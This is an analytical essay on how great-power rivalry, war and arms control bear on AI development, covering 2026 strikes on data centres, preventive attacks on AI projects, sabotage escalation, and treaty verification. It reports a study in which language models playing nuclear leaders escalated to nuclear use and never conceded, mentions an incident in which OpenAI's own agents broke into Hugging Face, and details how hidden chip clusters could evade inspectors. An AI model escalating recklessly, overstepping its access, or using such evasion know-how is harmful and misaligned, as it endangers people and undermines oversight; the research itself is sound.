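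The effect on researchers is harder to measure. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it prosecuted several academics over their ties to China. Many of the cases collapsed, but they gave other scientists a reason to avoid joint projects. Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, go further, claiming that the idea of AI as a zero-sum contest threatens innovation. Their evidence is 714 documents from the United Nations, NATO and two other organisations, which show how officials write about AI but don't measure the effect of rivalry on research. A scientist who leaves California for Beijing usually goes on working, so rivalry may mainly move progress from one country to another.

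### When war reaches the data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. The strikes cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. In September Amazon said it could not restore the data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had already rebuilt their services elsewhere from backups.

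RUSI thinks one of Iran's aims may have been to frighten investors away from America's allies in the Gulf. Iran had some success. By September, the Emirates were revising their plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). But the region still has cheap energy and a lot of money to invest, so its governments are more likely to change how they build than to stop building.

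Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres that autumn. Russia started on 23 September, and Ukraine then hit three Yandex data centres, one belonging to the social media company VK and one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* dates the Ukrainian strikes to 8–18 October. The Ukrainian strikes hit sites with about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

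The damage to Russian AI is disputed. The news site T-invariant spoke to computing specialists and concluded that fire and soot had probably damaged all three Yandex supercomputers badly. Meduza republished the article as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which warned that Russia might need years to replace the Nvidia chips. Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed but still offline, and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The specialists were inferring damage from the fires, while Yandex knows the condition of its machines but has a strong incentive to reassure its customers.

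The Council on Foreign Relations expects Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres to have a minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far behind the leaders. But the leading countries should worry about how cheap the attacks were. A drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six sites, but it lost three in four days. An attacker could also hit the electricity grid, as Russia has repeatedly done in Ukraine. A frontier training run that draws 100 megawatts can't continue for long without grid power, and large transformers may take more than a year to replace.

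Losing existing AI chips would still do less damage than losing the factories that make them. If the stock of chips doubles every year and new chips keep arriving, destroying a tenth of it sets the total back by less than two months, and destroying half sets it back by a year. Developers can also keep copies of a trained model in several countries, so losing hardware would delay them without destroying the model.

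### What a nuclear war would leave

No comparable estimate exists for nuclear war. The chip industry depends on factories in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, and a full war between the United States and Russia would probably destroy some of them. Even if TSMC's plants were untouched, they might have to close for lack of foreign parts or customers.

Existing AI might outlast the industry that made it. A data centre in Brazil or Australia could run a surviving copy of a model as long as it had electricity and working chips. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about a third would still work after ten years. Developers could train small models on them, but couldn't keep increasing computing power as they do today.

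Beyond this, almost everything is guesswork. The delay could be a few years or much more than a century, depending on which cities are hit, how many engineers survive and whether hungry people would spend scarce electricity on AI. A few nuclear weapons used in a war over Taiwan might destroy the chip factories but leave American data centres intact, with effects closer to those of the conventional war above. A war between India and Pakistan could leave the chip industry intact, though a severe nuclear winter might still disrupt the societies that run it. Macias's fear that militarised survivors would build AGI badly applies mainly to the longer delays.

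### How rivalry pays for AI

Much of the funding for early computing came from military competition. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, largely for Minuteman nuclear missiles and the Apollo programme. Few private customers could afford them, but the government's orders helped manufacturers learn to make them cheaply. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, funded the pioneering AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford and the network that grew into the internet.

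Research funding motivated by rivalry doesn't always produce results. In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese plan for intelligent computers. It spent about $1 billion over a decade without achieving the machine intelligence it had hoped for.

Armed forces are a much smaller customer today. The Pentagon's main cloud-computing contract, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is worth $9 billion. That is less than a tenth of the private investment AI attracted in 2022, and the contract covers much more than AI. Governments have committed more through industrial policy. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, and in 2024 China set up a third state chip fund, worth about $47 billion. Both governments wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers.

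Fear of a rival also helps companies that want light regulation. Nobody has measured how much rivalry speeds up AI progress. Private companies would spend heavily anyway because they expect large profits. But rivalry gives politicians a reason to approve power plants quickly and reject a pause, which may matter more than the subsidies.

War can also make a government want AI more while making it harder to build. Putin hopes AI will make up for a shortage of workers, which his war in Ukraine has made worse. Because of the war, Russia has also lost engineers, access to the best chips and some of its data centres.

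### Faster is not the same as safer

The direction of AI research may change even where its speed doesn't. The Cairo Review argues that American policy towards China prevents any worldwide agreement on AI safety, since no such agreement can work without China's government and companies. It cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

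"Prevents" is too strong, because China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, a year after the first sweeping chip controls, and presented its own AI safety institute in Paris in February 2025. The essay is more convincing about secrecy. When companies and governments hide their most advanced systems from foreign rivals, outside researchers can't study them either, and allied governments find it harder to tell how close anyone is to AGI. Military customers also want different abilities from AI, such as finding targets and breaking into networks, and some of these are dangerous even if the AI does exactly what its makers intend.

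| Form of rivalry | Effect on the speed of frontier AI | Effect on its direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or long blockade over Taiwan | Slows it, perhaps by a year or two | Armed forces may claim scarce chips | Good on concentration, speculative on the war |
| Chip export controls | Slow the target country, with little effect on the American frontier | A separate Chinese chip industry | Fair, but nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |
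| Attacks on data centres | Very little so far | More scattered and better protected sites | Good for the attacks of 2026 |
| Nuclear war | Could stop it for years or much longer | Unknown | Mostly guesswork |
| State money and lighter rules | Hasten it | More military work, less outside scrutiny | Strong for the Cold War, weaker today |

War would be a bad way to slow AI, even apart from the deaths. A war over Taiwan would delay AI without creating much of a compute overhang, since few new chips would accumulate, but safety researchers would lose chips too. Governments that had just fought each other would also be less likely to share what they learned or to stop building military AI.

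Short of war, rivalry probably speeds up AI progress on balance, though by how much is uncertain. If it speeds progress up by 5 per cent, AI gains about 18 days a year, more than the 12 days lost to the possible Taiwan war in the earlier example. Both figures are invented, but they show why a truce might delay AI more by easing the rivalry than it would save by making war less likely. A truce that also ended the chip controls would slow AI less.

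Export controls both help and hurt the case for someone who wants a pause. For now they slow China, one of the two leading countries, but they also encourage it to make its own chips, which no foreign company can count or withhold. A pause is easiest to check while a few companies supply everyone, and each year of rivalry makes that arrangement less likely to last.

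## Whether the race to general AI makes nuclear war more likely

The race to build AI could help cause a war, which could delay AI by years. The usual fear is that a government will attack because it expects to be helpless once its rival has superintelligence. How likely this is depends on what AI can do to nuclear forces and on what leaders believe it can do, which may be quite different.

### Striking before the rival finishes

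In a preventive attack, a state strikes to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence invites such an attack, using two assumptions that they take from supporters of racing:

- Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed opponent. This requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and some way to defeat nuclear deterrence.
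- Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, but they don't claim that either assumption is true.

Suppose an American project is close to success. Chinese leaders expect the finished system to make their nuclear weapons useless, so they have to act before it is ready. A cyberattack, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons might destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead, without an attack on American cities. The United States might retaliate with its full arsenal, but it would have strong reasons not to, and Chinese leaders might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

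Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they see a 50 per cent chance that the project will leave them at America's mercy, and that an attack would cut this to 20 per cent. If they consider subjugation half as bad as nuclear war, the attack reduces their expected harm by 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent of the harm of a nuclear war. They should attack if they think the chance of causing one is below 15 per cent. If they saw only a 5 per cent chance of subjugation and an attack would cut this to 2 per cent, the threshold would be 1.5 per cent. Yudkowsky's case for bombing a rogue data centre also weighs the risk of nuclear war against the harm an attack might prevent, but he feared the AI rather than its owner.

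Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack an American superintelligence project, and find fault with each. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but only in a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. China could also steal the technology instead of attacking, but then the United States would lose its lead. If American security were good enough to prevent theft, China would have more reason to attack, and a single secure site would be easier to hit.

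The evidence that governments would behave this way is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Washington didn't go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, which suggests that governments consider preventive attacks more often than they carry them out.

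Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that war requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. He doubts that China would necessarily have the motive. Its leaders might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then copy it, expecting to put AGI to better use. In that case they would want to spy on American laboratories, not destroy them. They might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI.

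### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Katzke and Futerman's first assumption holds only if AI can stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating. Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways this might happen. AI might reveal submarines' locations in a "transparent ocean", find every mobile launcher or build a missile defence that works. It could also generate deceptions that leave commanders unsure what is happening. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of these is.

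In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably won't make a disarming strike reliable. An attacker would have to find submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried weapons, then destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation nobody could rehearse realistically. Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be beyond any computer, and that defenders can make the task harder with decoys.

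Some arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. Suppose that a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Even if the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it destroys them all only 37 per cent of the time. If five missiles survive and missile defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each, it stops all five about a third of the time, which leaves the attacker with about a two-thirds chance of losing at least one city.

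This calculation assumes that each launcher survives or is lost independently of the others. But malware in the system that transmits launch orders might disable every launcher at once. Fearon replies that countries can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. The loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He is less certain about the radio links that submarines and mobile launchers need, which no country can isolate completely, but he expects good encryption to protect them.

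He also doesn't think a perfect missile shield would end deterrence, because a country could use underwater drones or smuggle weapons in. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. To illustrate smuggling, he cites Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields. But that attack damaged nuclear-capable bombers, so it also shows that a cheap surprise attack can damage part of a nuclear force.

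Fearon is probably right that no sensible government would feel sure that a disarming strike would work. But a government that thought nuclear war was about to start anyway might strike first to reduce the damage, since being hit by an enemy's five surviving missiles is far better than being hit by a hundred. He thinks war is more likely to start from this kind of mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned surprise attack.

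A country that learns a rival can track its submarines can't build new ones within a few months. It could adopt quicker measures, such as putting missiles on higher alert or letting local commanders launch them, but these make an accidental war more likely. Fearon acknowledges that restoring a weakened deterrent could be dangerous as well as expensive.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country has little reason to attack a rival's AI project, since its weapons would still protect it if the project succeeded, and the military case for racing is much weaker. But, as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that China has long deterred the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads. Policymakers seem to see AI, by contrast, as a contest in which second place means total defeat. If Chinese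 leaders believed this, they might attack to prevent a threat that was technically impossible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of preventive attack can restrain both sides. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none tries.

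"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a state might escalate its efforts to stop a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying, then secretly interfere with the rival's training runs or equipment. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supplies with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. The conflict could then grow into a wider war. According to the paper, states can already threaten each other's projects in this way, because large data centres can't withstand a determined attack. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal employees.

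MAIM would work rather like a pause on superintelligence that states enforce with threats instead of a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium hopeless, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could be sure that rivals had stopped. They hope the standoff will give states a reason to accept inspections, and don't intend it to last for decades.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what should trigger a response. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but companies approach superintelligence through a series of ordinary product improvements, and a rival would have to decide which of them began a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states set out the escalation ladder in advance and distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. A government could learn from the ladder how its rival might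 respond, but not which project would provoke the response. Mueller also notes that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise red line, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats over the past decade.

Poor visibility makes this problem worse. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a bid for superintelligence. An intelligence agency correctly identifies 90 per cent of these, but also wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the ordinary projects. The chance that a suspected project really is a bid for superintelligence is

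(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

About two in three acts of sabotage would therefore hit a project that threatened nobody. Inspections could improve these odds. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival is keeping to agreed limits, but they concede that this is speculative and would rely largely on spying for now.

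Secrecy also weakens the threat. If sabotage looks like an ordinary software fault, the victim may repair it and continue without learning that a rival objected. A government could also mistake a fault for sabotage. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. If something similar happened at a national laboratory during a crisis, officials might blame a foreign government and retaliate.

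The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to launch missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they won't need missiles, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, from which the United States withdrew in 2002.

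A state that fears attack also has reasons to ignore this advice. Mueller observes that placing a target near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable, and a state that trusts its defences won't want to leave its best laboratory exposed.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026 show that a nuclear power can suffer such attacks without using nuclear weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, since the two countries were already at war and none of those sites was about to produce a superintelligence.

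### When events outrun diplomacy

War could also become more likely because AI changes the world faster than governments can adjust. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, considers a period in which AI automates scientific research, including military research. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes "fundamental instability", when there is no peace that every side has an interest in keeping, from "failure to navigate", when there is such a peace but leaders don't reach it.

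Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 in the fighting, so each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war. Any division that gives each state more than 30 is better for both than fighting.

Suppose that one state will soon have an AI that lets it win any war easily. That state promises its rival 50, but nothing will stop it from taking everything later. If the rival doesn't believe the promise, it expects 30 from attacking now and nothing from waiting, which is a case of fundamental instability. If an outside guarantor could make the promise binding, peace would be possible again. But the two states might still fight if each overestimated its own strength and demanded 75, which would be a failure to navigate.

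Cotton-Barratt takes the theory from an older article by Fearon on why rational states go to war. A state may be unable to commit to future restraint, as in the example. It may also have secret information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate or conceal that strength. Rapid AI progress makes both problems worse, since the balance of power changes sooner and each side knows less about the other's latest technology. Leaders may also be tired, proud or badly advised. A dictator who expects AI to replace the soldiers and officials he depends on may worry less about how unpopular a war would be.

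Cotton-Barratt thinks helping leaders find a peace is probably easier than creating the conditions for one. He suggests educating officials about the strategic situation and reaching early agreement on how to share both the power and the wealth that AI brings. AI tools for negotiation and inspection might also help, but he expects the dangers to arrive before anyone has good reason to trust the tools.

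He doesn't offer a confident estimate of the risk, but he argues that even someone with no idea whether AI will raise or lower it should worry. Suppose that rapid AI progress is equally likely to divide the yearly risk of nuclear war by ten or multiply it by ten. Starting from 0.5 per cent, the risk becomes either 0.05 or 5 per cent. The average is about 2.5 per cent, five times the starting risk.

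Cotton-Barratt would welcome a lasting slowdown in AI but is warier of temporary pauses, because progress could be more explosive when a pause ended, or some states might continue developing AI in secret. A pause could still help if it came at the right time and governments used it to reach a common understanding of their situation. Like Bostrom's argument, this gives little support to a pause as early as 2023.

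### AI in warning and command

Even without a contest over superintelligence, AI could contribute to a nuclear war through the systems that detect attacks and advise leaders. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, and that the American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

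According to the article, such promises are easy to make because no leader wants to give up so important a decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi, has the authority to order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decision-making. This is good evidence about ordinary procurement, though a secret nuclear project might not appear in published requests.

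A human who makes the final decision still depends on data from the warning systems. Russia and the United States each use two methods to confirm an attack. Suppose each method has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. If the errors are independent, both of a country's methods will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. If the same AI model interprets the data from both, a single flaw in the model could make joint false alarms far more common. AI could also help by catching mistakes that tired operators miss, provided that its errors differ from those of the existing systems.

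The greater concern in AI Frontiers is weapons that leave leaders less time to respond. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and decide what to do. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first plan proposed. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials had time to reject some of the most dangerous options proposed in the first few days.

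### What happened when language models played at nuclear crisis

The most widely reported evidence on AI and nuclear decisions comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

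This table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear threshold | Threat of strategic attack | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling includes alerts and demonstrations. The tactical threshold is the point on Payne's scale at which a player uses smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He counts every move at or above that point as a crossing, so some crossings may be threats of strategic attack rather than actual explosions. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves to full strategic war.

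Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games. AI Frontiers summarises the study by saying that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. Payne's percentages for the tactical threshold correspond to 32 crossings in 42 appearances, counting each side of each game separately, so at least one side crossed it in at least 16 of the 21 games, and possibly in all of them.

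GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline, and in every game with a deadline. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats were poor deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

These results show that a model which seems restrained in one setting can be reckless in another. They are much weaker evidence about what governments would do. Payne ran only 21 games and told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. He also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story. Unlike real leaders, the models had no cities or families to lose. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models changed their decisions when researchers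 reworded a crisis or ran it again. It also cites a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Other experiments have produced fewer nuclear attacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study of five models, all of which escalated to some degree. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

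An AI Frontiers article objects that such games matter only if a leader hands the decision to an AI or follows its advice against his own judgement, and it considers both very unlikely. This is persuasive about handing over the decision but less so about advice, because an AI that summarises intelligence or drafts options can influence a president who has never consulted it directly. The article itself notes that AI-generated images have already misled the leaders of nuclear powers. To measure this danger, researchers would need to compare officials with and without AI advice in the same simulated crisis.

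### Could faster progress be safer?

In the opening chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives. In that period, governments don't know how advanced their rivals are or what those rivals would do with a breakthrough, so they assume the worst. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This period will be shorter if AI development is fast and visible enough for governments to follow.

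She also expects AGI to stabilize relations once it exists. It could predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Rival governments could use separate systems but agree on common methods for testing their forecasts. As their expectations converged, they would have fewer reasons to misread each other.

Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk doesn't rise too much. Suppose that ten years of slow progress carry a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war each year, or about 9.6 per cent in total. Three years of fast progress would carry a total risk of about 5.9 per cent if the yearly risk were 2 per cent, and about 11.5 per cent if it were 4 per cent. Cotton-Barratt's argument suggests that faster progress would raise the yearly risk, but nobody knows by how much.

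Kreps's argument also depends on both speed and openness, which may conflict. Racing governments have good reasons to hide their progress, and she acknowledges that an open state could suffer if its rival stayed secretive. In a fast race, each government might therefore have less reliable information about the other.

Payne's simulations give some reason to doubt that AI would prevent misunderstandings. The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but failed badly in some games with deadlines. In one, Claude had nearly won and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. A future AGI might predict opponents much better. But if rival leaders relied on forecasts with the same flaw, they could agree on a false prediction and become confident in it because they agreed.

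### What evidence would tell these views apart?

A few more years without nuclear war won't settle the dispute. Five peaceful years would be 90 per cent likely if the yearly risk were 2 per cent and 98 per cent likely if it were 0.5 per cent. More useful evidence would come from how weapons, governments and AI advisers behave before a war:

| What to examine | Evidence that the race is dangerous | Evidence that deterrence can cope |
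|---|---|---|
| Realistic exercises against submarines and mobile launchers | AI finds nearly all of them, even with decoys | Cheap countermeasures quickly hide them again |
| Nuclear alert levels after AI breakthroughs | States raise them and give AI as the reason | States leave them unchanged |
| Openness as AI improves | Laboratories and governments disclose less | Rivals can follow each other's progress more accurately |
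| Responses to sabotage of AI projects | The victim retaliates or hides its next project | The two sides clarify their limits and stop |
| Crisis exercises in which officials use AI advice | Officials misjudge rivals more often, especially near deadlines | Officials predict rivals better and find more compromises |

The results of submarine exercises would reveal the most about second-strike forces, but a navy that learned to track its rival's submarines would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders can more easily observe some changes in alert levels. For example, if China began to load many more of its stored warheads onto missiles soon after an American breakthrough in AI, that would be a warning sign, though analysts would have to rule out other causes, such as the American missile shield.

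## Whether rival states could agree and check each other

Governments that struggle to interpret each other's missile deployments would also have to judge whether a rival was keeping an agreement to pause AI development or great-power rivalry. Either agreement would have to specify what it forbids, how others would detect and respond to a breach, and when it ends. Supporters of an AI pause have worked out in some detail what to forbid and how to check compliance, but have weaker answers on how to punish breaches and when the pause should end. Supporters of a great-power truce have hardly begun to address any of these questions.

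### How inspectors would check a pause

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the treaty would mainly control chips because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals and ask at what point enforcement would fail. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants international limits on AI, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulties of enforcement.

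**Counting new chips** is the most manageable task, because so few factories make advanced chips, memory and packaging. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and track it until it was installed in a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile plants for 13 years and weigh or X-ray departing vehicles.

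**Finding existing chips** is harder. Each country would declare its own, and the others would search for any it had left out. Using public records, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had found the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the total. Governments could do better with spies, sales records and satellites. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) needs about 10 megawatts of electricity and a lot of cooling equipment for a fairly small building. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that large, which is few enough for inspectors to visit.

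**Checking what the chips do** requires access to the site. With present methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they answer users' questions, so inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow connections between chips. They could also install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. A site declared idle, for example, shouldn't be drawing 50 megawatts. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

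Chips could eventually report on their own use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's full draft, estimates that it would take two to five years to develop versions that a capable government couldn't defeat. Until then, monitoring would depend on people and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

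**Protecting whistle-blowers** helps most against large secret projects. If 200 people know about a hidden site and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If only 20 people know, it is about 18 per cent.

### A full treaty on paper

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries join later. The draft sets these limits:

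| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² operations, within the limits above | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
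| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The limit on clusters is meant to support the limits on training. At the fairly optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore keep their equipment, but using it to break the ban would be impractical.

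The ban is strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded its limit of 10²⁴ training operations, and DeepSeek's R1 had used about four times that amount. People could keep using these models but not train them much further. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill begins at 10²⁵ operations, and some of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

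Governments would have 120 days to declare their clusters and move the chips into monitored facilities. They would update their declarations every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it admits international inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

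A council of the United States and China would supervise a technical body that could change the limits. The head of that body could make urgent changes for 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree. Neither government could outvote the other, and each would keep using its own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

The draft provides for dispute resolution, diplomatic pressure and sanctions in response to a breach, and ultimately for action to disrupt the project. The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them when safety researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and there is an internationally monitored project to build advanced AI carefully.

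The treaty's proponents acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty. That is unsurprising, since an American company would need a Chinese official's signature to train even a medium-sized model.

### What could escape the inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the first part of a pause to fail would be the search for hidden chips. The next table combines their account of what makes a site visible with Scher and colleagues' assumed speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100. The last column uses the illustrative frontier run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations from the background section.

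| Hidden H100s | Electricity | What outsiders could notice | Time to reach the ban | Time for a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 41 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 28 hours | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 11 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 111 years |

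Inspectors could therefore miss many breaches of the 10²⁴ limit, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips couldn't yet produce a frontier model in a useful time. A cluster of 10,000 could, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites would usually find one that nobody was trying to hide. They can't rule out that a government could hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

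Better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips could match today's illustrative frontier model in 15 days instead of 13 months. After a little more than five years, anyone could match that model with no more than 10²⁴ operations.

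The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. It also restricts research into training a model across many small sites, because a government could otherwise split 10,000 chips into 667 groups of 15. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

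The limits on research are the least convincing part of the design. A few experts who moved to a country outside the treaty could take a lot of knowledge with them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check such limits but leaves open which research they should forbid. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

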